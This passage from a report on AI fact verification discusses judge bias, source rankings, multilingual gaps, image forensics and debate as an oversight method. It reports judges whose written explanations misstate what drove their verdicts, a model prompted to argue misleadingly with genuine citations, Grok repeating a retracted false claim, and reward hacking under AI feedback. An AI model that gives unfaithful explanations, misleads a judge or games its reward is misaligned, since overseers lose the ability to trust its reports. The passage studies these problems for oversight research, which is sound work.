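A shift of 6 points in 100 pairs is weak evidence about any one judge, but all six judges shifted in the same direction. Education had an even larger effect on some judges of the stories, at 65 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 74 for Qwen3. Gender and ethnicity labels had small and mostly inconsistent effects, though 100 pairs are too few to rule out a bias of a few points.

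The judges' explanations were a poor guide to these effects. The human or AI label appeared in no more than 2% of any judge's explanations. Qwen3's explanations of its factual verdicts mentioned the author's ethnicity 46% of the time, but swapping that label shifted those verdicts by only 3 points. An auditor who read only the explanations would miss most of the bias and might infer bias that did not exist.

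Marioriyad and colleagues count any shift as a fault, because a judge should assess the text. That is clearly right for stories but less clear for factual answers, since a true statement that an expert wrote the answer is some evidence when the judge cannot check a technical point. The labels in the experiment were invented, but the judges could not detect this. The preference for "educated" authors is harder to defend when the subject is something a person saw, because schooling has little to do with whether the resident could recognise water in a classroom.

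Signs of low status may also affect a model's marks more consistently than signs of high status. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four models mark 500 abstracts on ten criteria, including grammar. The models first saw only the author's name, then the name with a strong or weak invented CV. In another test, the researchers attached famous scientists' names to 1,000 abstracts. Weak CVs lowered the marks more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. The smallest model, Llama3-8B, was the least affected.

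Selecting abstracts with extreme scores may have exaggerated these effects. Many abstracts already had full marks, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for rises among the lowest-scoring tenth and for falls among the highest-scoring tenth. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average after any change to a prompt, and the experiment had no neutral CV for comparison.

### When the ranking is right

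A verifier that trusted a government agency over an anonymous account would be better than one that trusted every source equally. Agencies often have records, trained staff and legal duties, and if they are right more often, favouring them will reduce errors on average. Schuster and colleagues regard trust in institutions as generally good, but they do not think any ranking of sources is right in every context. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

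A fixed ranking of sources fails when the institution is mistaken, as the textbooks were about human chromosomes, and it gives no help when the institution says nothing. *Information Disorder and Resilience in the Global South*, by Seward, Wasserman and colleagues, draws on 127 interviews in ten countries. In it, Arab fact-checkers describe "silent communicator syndrome", in which officials are unwilling or unable to provide information, especially when a crisis breaks out. State-owned media in the region have often repeated government statements, so the two highest-ranked types of source may not be independent. Fact-checkers do not always supply the missing information. Only six of 77 surveyed in 2024 said holding public figures to account was their top priority, and many avoid checking prominent people for their own safety.

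The ranking is most dangerous when the institution is a party to the dispute. In Flint, a verifier that ranked government above private individuals would have favoured the officials who dismissed complaints about the water, even though they were defending their own decision to change the supply. Kay and colleagues add that an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease was concealed through political manoeuvring to protect reputations.

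Suppose that a resident reports that the 1987 flood reached the school, with the likelihood ratio of 8 used earlier, and the council denies it. The value of the denial depends on whether the council has something to lose:

| The council's position | Chance of a denial if the flood happened | Chance of a denial if it did not | Ratio of the denial | Probability of the flood after both statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
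| No stake in the answer | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.056 | 0.31 |
| Would owe compensation | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The two statements are the same in both rows. A verifier that judges only by the type of source would accept the council's statement each time, while one that accounts for who stands to lose would accept the resident's in the second row.

### How often doubted claims are true

A verifier's errors also depend on its prior estimate of the share of claims that are true. Collections of fact-checks are a misleading basis for this estimate because fact-checkers mostly choose to check claims that turn out to be false.

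People on X often reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether it is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) draws on 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 posts in the main sample and judged 51.4% of those true.

Grok's verdicts can be wrong. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's search model check a sample of them. Excluding claims it could not resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's judgements as the standard changed the estimated share of true posts only slightly, to 50.2%. But the two AI systems could share errors. An earlier study that Wack and Warren cite compared Grok with professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

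Professional fact-checkers rated 8% of claims true in a dataset of nearly 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations. Among organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share rated true was 1.1%. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no, rated 73.7% true. This suggests that the low figures elsewhere depend heavily on how organisations choose claims. Organisations with limited staff have good reason to concentrate on harmful falsehoods.

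Users of X's Community Notes write notes on posts and rate each other's notes, but the system can display a note only if it calls the post misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and X showed none of them to readers. Raters marked these notes "Helpful" 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading. In March 2022, X stopped giving confirming notes an overall status based on their ratings, because raters often said that the posts did not need a note. It resumed later that year, but these notes still cannot earn the "Helpful" status required for display. The raters' objection is fair for ordinary true posts, but weaker for posts that people have publicly questioned.

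A verifier that learned from this imbalance could reject true claims. Suppose a developer trains a verifier on fact-checkers' verdicts, and it learns a prior probability of 8% that a claim is true. Evidence supporting a claim with a likelihood ratio of 8 would raise the odds from 0.087 to 0.70, a probability of 0.41, so the verifier would still rate the claim as more likely false than true. With a prior of 51.4%, the same evidence would raise the probability to 0.89.

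It is uncertain whether real verifiers make this mistake. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier et al., 2025) describes a test of nearly 13,000 claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, in which ChatGPT was more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The result is from 2023, and a model trained specifically on fact-checks might behave differently.

### Languages and places with few records

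Saju and colleagues tested five models on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but gave no verdict on 43% of the claims. Llama 3.1 8B was 63% accurate and gave no verdict on about 10%. The researchers found significant gaps between languages.

The researchers' selection of claims limits what the test can establish about places with few records. They used only claims from fact-checking organisations and removed languages with fewer than 100 claims. None of the 30 remaining languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa. They also removed claims that depended heavily on a photograph or video.

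*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with more than 18,000 claims in ten African languages and English. For the health claims, translators put the same World Health Organization documents into every language, so missing information cannot explain differences between languages. Retrieval was still worse in the African languages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking relevant text near the top, Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 0.18 in English and averaged 0.10 in the African languages. AfriE5, a model adapted to African languages, roughly doubled the African average to 0.22 but still scored higher in English, at 0.30.

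The models judging the claims also had trouble with African languages. Giving one of them, AfriqueQwen-14B, a few worked examples improved its performance by up to 43%, and fine-tuning on the task raised accuracy by up to 26%. Developers can therefore fix much of this weakness.

The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that every model it compared had its lowest average scores in African languages, on tasks such as reading comprehension and translation. It also found these languages badly under-represented in Wikipedia and in FineWeb-2, a large collection of web text. A shortage of Wikipedia articles affects both a verifier's training and the evidence it can check claims against, because developers use Wikipedia for both.

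The language of the evidence can affect how well a model checks a claim, even when the claim is in English. *ORBIT* (2026) tested small models that check claims against text and images. With English claims, Gemma 4 scored 48.1% when the evidence was in English, 37.1% when it was in Welsh and 35.3% when it was in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. The paper describes the results for its low-resource languages as close to random. Even the English score was poor, so these results are weak evidence about larger models.

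Faulty evidence widens the accuracy gap between languages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested models on 190 claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian, first with good evidence and then with corrupted versions. Misleading edits to the English evidence cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 80% to 17%. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that judges claims by the evidence it receives will follow an edited document. But the losses were larger in languages with fewer resources, and translating Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much of the difference.

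These studies measure how well models handle a language. Whether anyone has recorded the facts is a separate problem, which a village with fluent English speakers and no local newspaper would still have. Annotators wrote the AfrIFact claims from existing documents, so the dataset contains no claims known to be true but missing from the record. None of these studies reports how often verifiers reject true claims from poorly documented places.

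### The charge of epistemic injustice

Kay and colleagues argue that generative AI can wrong people as well as misinform them. They extend Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice to four cases. A model may repeat prejudices from its training data to a very large audience. People may deliberately use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group. A model may misrepresent people's experiences because it lacks the relevant cultural knowledge, as when the image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors the broad grins of modern American selfies. A model may also give people worse or different information because of who they are or what language they speak.

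Kay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kazenwadel and Steinert, who asked GPT-3.5 in different languages about deaths in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, the model gave a lower average figure in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, and for Israeli strikes it gave higher figures in Arabic than in Hebrew. A verifier that relied on such a model's memory could accept a survivor's account in one language and reject it in another.

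Most of their other examples concern what models write, not which claims models accept. But they also point out that a disbelieved speaker is harmed more when people give the machine more credibility than it deserves, which applies directly to verifiers. An automated verdict against the resident may look impartial to everyone who reads it, while a neighbour's doubt is only one person's opinion.

*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) includes the philosopher Keith Harris's concept of epistemic domination, in which one party can control what evidence is available to another. Designers have this power when they choose a verifier's evidence pool. Harris does not consider it always unjust, since parents have the same power over their children and often use it for the children's benefit. By that standard, we should ask whether the designers' choice benefits the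 people whose claims the verifier judges.

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to put numbers on such harms. For testimonial injustice, their measure is

deficit = |r − c|

where r is a speaker's reliability and c is the credibility that the hearer gives her. If the resident's reliability is 0.8 and a verifier gives her a credibility of 0.5, the deficit is 0.3. It counts as an injustice when such gaps are systematic and stem from prejudice about identity. The researchers then use measures of inequality from economics to describe how the deficits are spread across people and groups.

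Quaresmini and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated recommendation system, so it has not yet been used to measure an injustice by a real verifier. That would require knowing r, which is the hard part. The formula also gives 0.3 when a newspaper with a reliability of 0.6 receives a credibility of 0.9. They focus on deficits and leave such excesses to later work, but note that excess credibility for one speaker can cause a deficit for another.

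Defenders of strict sourcing can reply that unrecorded claims are easy to invent. If verifiers gave full credit to anyone who wrote "I was there", people would soon fabricate such reports in bulk. The victims might include the groups that Kay and colleagues want to protect. The researchers cite a US Senate report which found that Russian operations around the 2016 election disproportionately targeted African Americans, and they also count fabricated attacks on a group's credibility as an injustice.

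The risk of fabrication is a good reason to give an unchecked report less weight. Suppose that fabrication raises the chance of receiving a flood report when there was no flood from 0.1 to 0.5. The report's likelihood ratio then falls from 8 to 1.6, and it raises the probability of the flood from 0.50 to only 0.62. But a ratio of 1.6 still slightly favours the claim, so the risk of fabrication does not justify counting the report against it. The same concern applies to much of the material verifiers now accept, since a chatbot can invent a web page or a reference as easily as a witness.

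### The missing test

Researchers have measured which sources models favour, how labels change verdicts, and how accuracy varies by language, but none of the studies described here measures how many more true claims fail because they rest on a person's word instead of a document. Schuster and colleagues used fictional facts, so neither value was true. Marioriyad and colleagues measured whether verdicts changed, not whether they were wrong. The AuthorityBench experiments used true and false claims, but all their sources were formal publications.

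A direct test would use matched claims, which are equally likely to be true and differ only in the type of source. For each type s,

false-rejection rate(s) = rejected true claims with source s / all true claims with source s

and the cost of relying on testimony is

gap = false-rejection rate(witness) − false-rejection rate(document)

Researchers could use the district's flood register to establish which claims are true. They would pick several hundred buildings, some flooded and some not, and keep the register out of the verifier's evidence. They would write each claim in two versions of equal length and detail, one attributed to a resident who was there and the other to a local newspaper. About 200 true claims in each version would give a good chance of detecting a rise in false rejections from 10% to 20%. "Refuted" and "not enough information" should be separate outcomes, because leaving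 a true claim open is a milder mistake than calling it false.

The false claims are necessary because a verifier that accepted everything would have no false rejections. They also help to explain a gap. Here are invented results for two verifiers:

| Verifier | Source | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Newspaper | 10% | 20% |
| A | Resident | 40% | 5% |
| B | Newspaper | 10% | 20% |
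| B | Resident | 40% | 20% |

Both verifiers have a gap of 30 points. Verifier A applies a stricter standard to residents' claims and accepts fewer of their false ones. When it accepts a resident's claim, the likelihood ratio is 60 / 5, or 12, compared with 90 / 20, or 4.5, for a newspaper's claim. Verifier B rejects just as many true claims from residents but catches no extra false ones, so its ratio for residents' claims is only 3. Where false claims do great harm, a developer might defend A's strictness but not B's.

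Matched claims can show the harm a source ranking does, but not whether the ranking reflects the sources' actual reliability, because the design makes residents and newspapers equally reliable. Testing that would require real reports. Researchers could interview residents, collect newspaper articles about the same buildings, and compare both with the register. Suppose the residents' reports were right 80% of the time and the newspapers' 90%. A verifier with an average confidence of 0.9 in the newspapers and 0.5 in the residents would trust the newspapers the right amount and the residents far too little. The 0.3 gap for residents is the deficit in Quaresmini and colleagues' formula, calculated with measured rather than assumed reliability.

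## Photographs, recordings and measurements as evidence

The flood claim rests on a photograph as well as on two people's memories. A photograph isn't subject to errors of memory, but somebody has to say that it shows the school in 1987, and a verifier then has to check whether the picture supports that.

A picture or recording supports a claim only if it is authentic, comes from the right place and time, and shows what the person presenting it says it shows. It is authentic if a camera or microphone captured it and nobody has since changed it in a way that matters.

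A picture shared as evidence of an event may be fabricated, or it may be a real photograph taken somewhere else. During NASA's Artemis II mission around the Moon in April 2026, people shared a picture of a lunar crater with the Earth behind it. The picture was almost certainly AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *‘Photo from Artemis II’ of moon crater with Earth in background* (2026). PolitiFact found that some other supposed mission pictures were real photographs of the Moon, taken from Earth by independent photographers.

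The hardest failure to catch is a genuine recording presented with a false message. In May 2025, social media users claimed that a video of people queuing and cheering for food at an aid site in Rafah was AI-generated. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, found no signs of that. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) concludes that the footage was real but that its framing falsely suggested that Palestinians welcomed the organisation running the site.

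A measurement needs the same checks. A river gauge reading from 1987 is evidence about the school only if the gauge was working, the record gives its location and the time of the reading, and a river at that height would have reached the building.

### What each method can prove

A reverse image search compares a picture with an index of online pictures. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) explains that tools such as TinEye turn a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns into a digital fingerprint and look for matches. If a reliably dated copy appeared before the alleged event, the picture doesn't show that event. A copy dated after the event proves only that the picture existed by that date, and the oldest copy in the index may not be the original.

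As with text, finding no match counts against a picture only if the search would probably have found a genuine one. Full Fact's *Fake image of Earth from Artemis II mission shared online* notes that one image was missing from NASA's official channels, its mission galleries and the astronauts' own pages. That is good evidence against the image because NASA publishes its pictures, whereas finding no match for a family snapshot is almost no evidence against it.

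Geolocation means working out where the camera stood by matching signs, rooflines or hills with maps and other photographs. It can identify a location precisely, even for a picture that has never been online. Dates are harder to establish because a street may look the same for ten years. A correct location also doesn't rule out a staged scene or a later alteration.

Forensic detection means looking for signs of fabrication in the file itself, some of which are visible. After a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, people shared a picture that supposedly showed funeral prayers for the girls who died. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* (2026) noticed that the photo frames beside two of the bodies were identical. Other signs can be detected only with software. One is SynthID, a watermark developed by Google that puts an invisible pattern in an image. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran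 footballer holding pink school bag is AI* used such a watermark to trace a picture to OpenAI's tools.

An AI watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool produced or processed the file. Finding none is only weak evidence that no AI tool was used, because some generators don't add one. A watermark also doesn't show that the whole scene is invented. EBU Spotlight's *Artemis II* describes a collage that seems to be based on a real NASA photograph from 1969, although SynthID detected a watermark across most of it.

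The footballer picture was a fake of something that really happened. Genuine images from March show members of Iran's team holding school bags in memory of the dead. A verifier that detects such a fake should discard it and return to its earlier odds that the claim is true, because marking the claim "refuted" would be a false rejection.

### Signed records of origin

All these methods reconstruct a picture's history after the event. The C2PA standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets cameras and programs record that history as it happens. The record may include the device, the time, the place and any edits. The camera or program also computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if the image data changes, and signs the record and the hash with a private key. A verifier checks the signature against the signer's public certificate,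 then recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. Editing software can add its own signed record that refers to the earlier one.

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key vouched for the record and that the signed content hasn't changed since, but not that the record is true. The camera's clock may be wrong, and a camera pointed at a screen can produce a correctly signed photograph of a fake. An AI image generator can also sign its output, with a record that the image is AI-generated, so a verifier has to read the record, not just check that it exists.

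A missing signature does not show that an image is fake, because most older cameras can't sign images and platforms may strip the signature when someone uploads a picture. Suppose that 2% of genuine pictures reach a verifier with the camera's signature intact and that no fakes have one. A missing signature then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 (genuine to fake), which barely changes the odds that the picture is genuine. If 95% of genuine pictures arrived signed, the ratio would be 0.05, and an unsigned picture would deserve suspicion.

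Even then, some witnesses would have good reasons to send unsigned pictures. Alimardani and Rigot describe photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz, taken during the Iranian government's crackdown on protesters in January 2026. The photographs show only the ground, because anyone who raised a phone higher risked being seen. A record of the device, time and place could identify the photographer. Alimardani and Rigot want cameras and editing software to create provenance records by default, and platforms to preserve them. But they also recommend apps such as Proofmode and Tella, which let witnesses control the identifying data.

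### What a caption or transcript leaves out

Many verifiers read a caption, description or transcript instead of examining the photograph, recording or measurement itself. That text is testimony about the item, and it sometimes comes from a person or program that had no other information about the event.

The chatbots in the *Columbia Journalism Review* test mostly described each photograph in words and searched for the description. One of them, o4-mini-high, misidentified a house in Morocco damaged by the 2023 earthquake as a shelled home in Ukraine. The description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both pictures. Spatial details, such as the position of the window or the shape of the hole, distinguish them, but the description left these out. Similarly, "a school surrounded by water" would fit thousands of photographs, while the height of the water against one doorstep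 might settle the flood claim.

Transcripts also lose tone of voice, and they may omit a long pause or a second person prompting the speaker. If the resident says "Oh, it never floods here" sarcastically, the transcript contains a flat denial. Speech recognition adds errors, since "fifteen" can become "fifty" and "can't" can become "can", and translation can change the meaning further. A program that checks quotations against a transcript with such errors will confirm words that nobody said.

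A verifier can use a transcript as a convenient index to the recording and check the recording itself when the verdict depends on a particular word or tone.

### How well current models do

In a 2025 *Columbia Journalism Review* test, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism showed seven chatbots ten genuine photographs by press photographers. It asked them to say whether each was real and to identify its location, date and source. Only 14 of 280 answers got the location, date and photographer all right. Every chatbot called at least one photograph AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so with six.

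GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza. Its stated reason was that a thorough search had found no copy in reputable outlets, where such a striking scene would probably have appeared. This reasoning is sound when the search is good, but the photograph had been widely published, so the failure to find it showed only that the search was poor.

A single detail can lead an AI model to place a photograph in the wrong city. Perplexity correctly identified the city, date and photographer of a picture of the 2024 Valencia floods, using clues that included a Spanish number plate and the muddy brown water. Grok identified much the same clues but gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach", and placed the flood in Venice. However, Columbia Journalism Review reports that some ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at geolocation in a separate test by the investigative group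 Bellingcat, so models can be good at suggesting places for a person to check.

These models are more than a year old, but more recent tests still find serious errors. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors over five months. Most of the models said a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* showed it was fake by comparing it with real photographs of the damage. Some chatbots still gave wrong answers after the charity had published its checks.

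The 39 errors are a count, not a rate, and they include mistakes about wars and royal quarrels as well as images. Chatbots did better in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, where they mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). This may be because a written story gives a text search something to match, while a new image often doesn't. The two tests used different questions, though, so they can't establish this.

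*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 352 test claims, each taken from a real fact-check and containing text and at least one image. Systems had to find evidence and choose among "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting/cherry-picking". A correct verdict earned credit only if the system had also found about 30% of the annotators' evidence. A baseline built on Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.11. The best of six entries, by a team called HUMANE, scored 0.55, earning credit on 192 of the 352 claims.

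The score is a poor measure of false rejections, because 78% of the test claims were refuted and only 14%, about 49 claims, were supported. A system could reject most of the true claims and still score well. The training set is even more lopsided, with about 13 supported claims among 793, so a verifier trained on it would have hardly any examples of pictures used truthfully.

Most of the evidence was also text. Fact-checkers had used reverse image search on 67% of the test claims and analysed the image itself on 21%, but images made up only 1.6% of the annotated answers. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), by another entrant, reproduces a prompt that gives a model the claim's images and web pages found by reverse image search. The prompt introduces each page as one that appeared with "a picture similar to" the one in the claim. The model must work out whether the two pictures are the same, or it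 may repeat the mistake with the kitchens.

### ScamCourt: checking the citation, then the picture

A program can easily check that a quotation appears in a transcript, but it is much harder to check that a video frame shows what someone says it shows. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ScamCourt, a system in which one AI debater argues that a YouTube video is a scam, another argues that it is not, and each then rebuts the other. A program marks a quotation as verified if it appears word for word in the named source, and a frame reference as verified if the frame exists. An AI judge then examines the frames and text and decides whether they support the arguments.

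The researchers tested the system on 1,324 videos, including 436 scams and 543 innocent videos with features that might suggest a scam, such as an offer of rewards.

| System | Accuracy | Scams caught | Innocent videos flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 88.0% | 89.2% | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 85.3% | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 84.9% | 8.6% | 14.0% |
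| Qwen3-VL 8B, no special training | 82.3% | 90.8% | 21.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained without debates | 92.7% | 87.4% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| ScamCourt with Qwen3-VL 8B | 93.4% | 85.3% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| ScamCourt with GLM-4.1V 9B | 94.4% | 89.9% | 3.4% | 5.2% |

Most of the advantage over the large commercial models probably comes from training on similar videos, which those models did not receive. ScamCourt's version of Qwen flagged about 17 fewer innocent videos than Qwen with ordinary training, but missed about nine more scams. Live debate added less. Without it, the debate-trained judge was 93.3% accurate and flagged 6.1% of the 543 look-alikes, so the debate prevented about nine false flags.

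One video shows why ScamCourt's judge needs to see a video's images. GPT-6.1-sol misclassified the video, titled "Is Bitconnect a scam?", as an investigation. But the description invited viewers to join through the speaker's own link, and the screen showed a page promising daily profit. ScamCourt's judge cited that page when it called the video a scam.

An argument can mislead even when its citations are accurate. Researchers had GPT-5.5 argue for the wrong verdict using only genuine quotations and frames, then showed one of these arguments to each judge. GLM-4.1V without special training abandoned 57.6% of its correct verdicts, compared with 4.4% for ScamCourt's specially trained version. Gemini and Claude, also without special training, abandoned fewer than 1%. Checking that a citation exists does not protect against such arguments, so the outcome depends on how well the judge interprets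 the evidence.

The judge also receives only twelve still frames from each video, reduced to roughly 384 by 384 pixels, and a transcript from the speech recognition program Whisper, which translates other languages into English. The judge may therefore miss small print or a gesture made between frames. GPT-5.5 drafted the labels and people checked them against the videos, so the labels reflect what a video appears to offer, not whether any viewer lost money.

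### Cheap fakes and easy denials

Generative AI makes false pictures much cheaper to produce. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks. Such pictures can also reach the public through sources that a verifier would normally trust. The German broadcaster DW describes how AI-manipulated pictures from Iran reached *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster RTL through four picture agencies. All four had obtained them from the French agency Abaca Press, which got them from the Iranian agency SalamPix. A verifier that counted the four agencies as separate reputable sources would have missed that the pictures all came from a single doubtful one.

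The same technology makes genuine pictures easier to dismiss, an effect that researchers named the "liar's dividend" in 2018. After the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. The fake picture of funeral prayers that *Dawn* exposed concerned the same deaths, so a verifier that either trusted or distrusted every picture of the funeral would have been wrong about one of the two.

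Supposed signs of AI can mislead as well. Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money for food in Gaza, had to argue that he was real after people noticed garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Misspelled English is common on mass-produced textiles, so the garbled text was poor evidence of a fake.

Fakes also give people a pretext for denying real events. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* reports that fact-checkers associated with the Iranian regime cited AI-modified protest pictures as evidence that the protests were staged. Digital Camera World's *Viral photos being used to claim Artemis II footage is fake* reports that people used AI-generated pictures of the Artemis II crew in front of a green screen to claim that the genuine footage was fake.

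AI verifiers can also mislead people about photographs. In 2025 Grok wrongly told users that a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* reports that Grok sometimes apologised and later repeated the claim, and that people cited its answers as evidence. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* reports that after Grok made a similar error about another photograph from Gaza, users accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation for printing the photograph.

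A claim that a picture is fake is also testimony, and it is worthless from someone who would call the picture fake even if it were real. A specific reason that can be checked, such as two identical photo frames, can count for much more.

### The baker's photograph

A verifier would want more than an emailed scan to establish that the photograph is authentic. The baker's family may still have the print, perhaps with a processing laboratory's stamp on the back, or the negative, which would be harder to forge. The lack of a digital signature is irrelevant for a picture from 1987, and one would expect a reverse image search to find no match for a print kept in a drawer.

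The place is probably easy to confirm by comparing the school's doorway and roofline with the building today. The year is harder to confirm. If the picture shows a car model first sold in 1985 but not the extension the school built in 1989, it dates from between those years. The picture must also show floodwater at the school wall, not just a large puddle in the playground.

The table uses invented probabilities to show how far these checks should shift belief from even odds. The last row assumes that someone might fake a picture of a flood only if the flood never happened.

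| What the verifier has | Chance of having it if the flood reached the school | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine but undated photograph | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.67 |
| A genuine photograph from 1985–89 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.96 |
| A scan that seems to be from 1985–89 but could be AI-generated | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2.3 | 0.69 |

The undated photograph is weak evidence mainly because it might show an earlier flood. Dating it removes most of that doubt, but the photograph could still be fake, so it remains almost as weak until somebody examines the print.

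The verifier should also ask whether the two residents have seen the photograph. If it hung in the bakery for thirty years, their memories of the water may partly be memories of the picture, and their reports would not be independent of it.

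## How judges in AI debates handle evidence they cannot check

A judge that cannot examine the baker's print could listen to two AI systems argue about whether it shows the 1987 flood. Researchers have proposed debates like this to help people, or weaker AI systems, supervise systems that know more than they do. Whether a debate helps depends largely on who has the evidence and what the judge can check.

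### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hypothesized that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win debates should learn to argue honestly, because its opponent would expose dishonest arguments.

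Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a typical version. One debater had to defend a true statement and the other a false one. Both wrote an opening argument of up to 100 words without seeing the other's. In the second and third rounds, both read the transcript so far and again wrote simultaneously. The judge then read the whole debate and chose a statement. The researchers also prepared a copy of each debate with the arguments in the opposite order, in case the order affected the verdict.

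Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The comparison shows how much an opponent adds. In many experiments, however, the consultant has to defend a false answer half the time, which may make consultancy an artificially weak baseline. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore used open consultancy, where the consultant works out its own answer and then defends it.

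### What a confirmed quotation proves

Some of the best-known evidence for debate comes from experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024). Judges answered reading-comprehension questions about long texts that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the text, and a program confirmed the quotations that matched it. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

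A confirmed quotation proves only that the words are in the text, not that the text is right or that the debater has quoted it fairly. Suppose the hidden text is the Parish Chronicle for 1988, and a debater quotes "the water came up to the school". The program confirms the quotation, but the sentence continues "or so the boys told their parents". ScamCourt's judges faced the same difficulty with arguments that used only genuine quotations and still pointed to the wrong verdict.

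A confirmed quotation is much more useful when an opponent who has read the same text can supply the missing words. In an invented example, a debater with a true answer can find a quotation that seems to establish it 95% of the time. A debater with a false answer can still do so 60% of the time, because a long text contains something to support most positions. The opponent can find words that undercut the quotation 10% of the time if the answer is true and 80% of the time if it is false.

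| What the judge sees | Chance if the answer is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confirmed quotation, with no opponent | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| A confirmed quotation that the opponent fails to undercut | 0.86 | 0.12 | 7.1 |
| A confirmed quotation that the opponent undercuts | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Most of the evidence comes from the opponent's failure rather than the quotation. If the opponent had never seen the Chronicle, it would fail equally often against true and false answers, and the ratio would stay at 1.6.

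### When the judge can read the passage

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge, like the debaters, can read the passage. Elasky and colleagues take this to mean that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge evaluate it. Carro and colleagues note that without hidden information, debate has not consistently beaten having the judge answer alone.

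Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call the hidden passage an artificial barrier. They argue that a lack of information is a poor stand-in for a lack of ability, since a judge with every relevant document may still be unable to detect a sophisticated lie. This criticism is fair if the goal is to supervise an AI system that writes proofs or large programs, but the usual difficulty with claims about the flood is missing information. The hidden-passage experiments are a good model of a debater that has a scanned newspaper the judge has not seen, but they fit the resident's claim poorly because neither debater was in the village in 1987.

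Jiang and colleagues propose having AI systems collaborate instead of compete. Two systems that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and they continue until they agree or run out of turns. On expert-level exam questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% with standard debate, which is about what they would get by guessing between the two answers.

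The method assumes that both systems are trying to find the truth, and they can end up agreeing on a wrong answer. In the flood example, two such systems might quickly agree that the crux is the date of the photograph. A person would then know what to ask the baker's family, but the systems could not settle the date by discussing it.

### A critic in training

Researchers can also use debate to supply the reward that trains a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems similar to those in an American school competition. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge provides the reward. The researchers chose mathematics so that they could compare the judge's verdicts with the true answers, which they kept out of the debate training.

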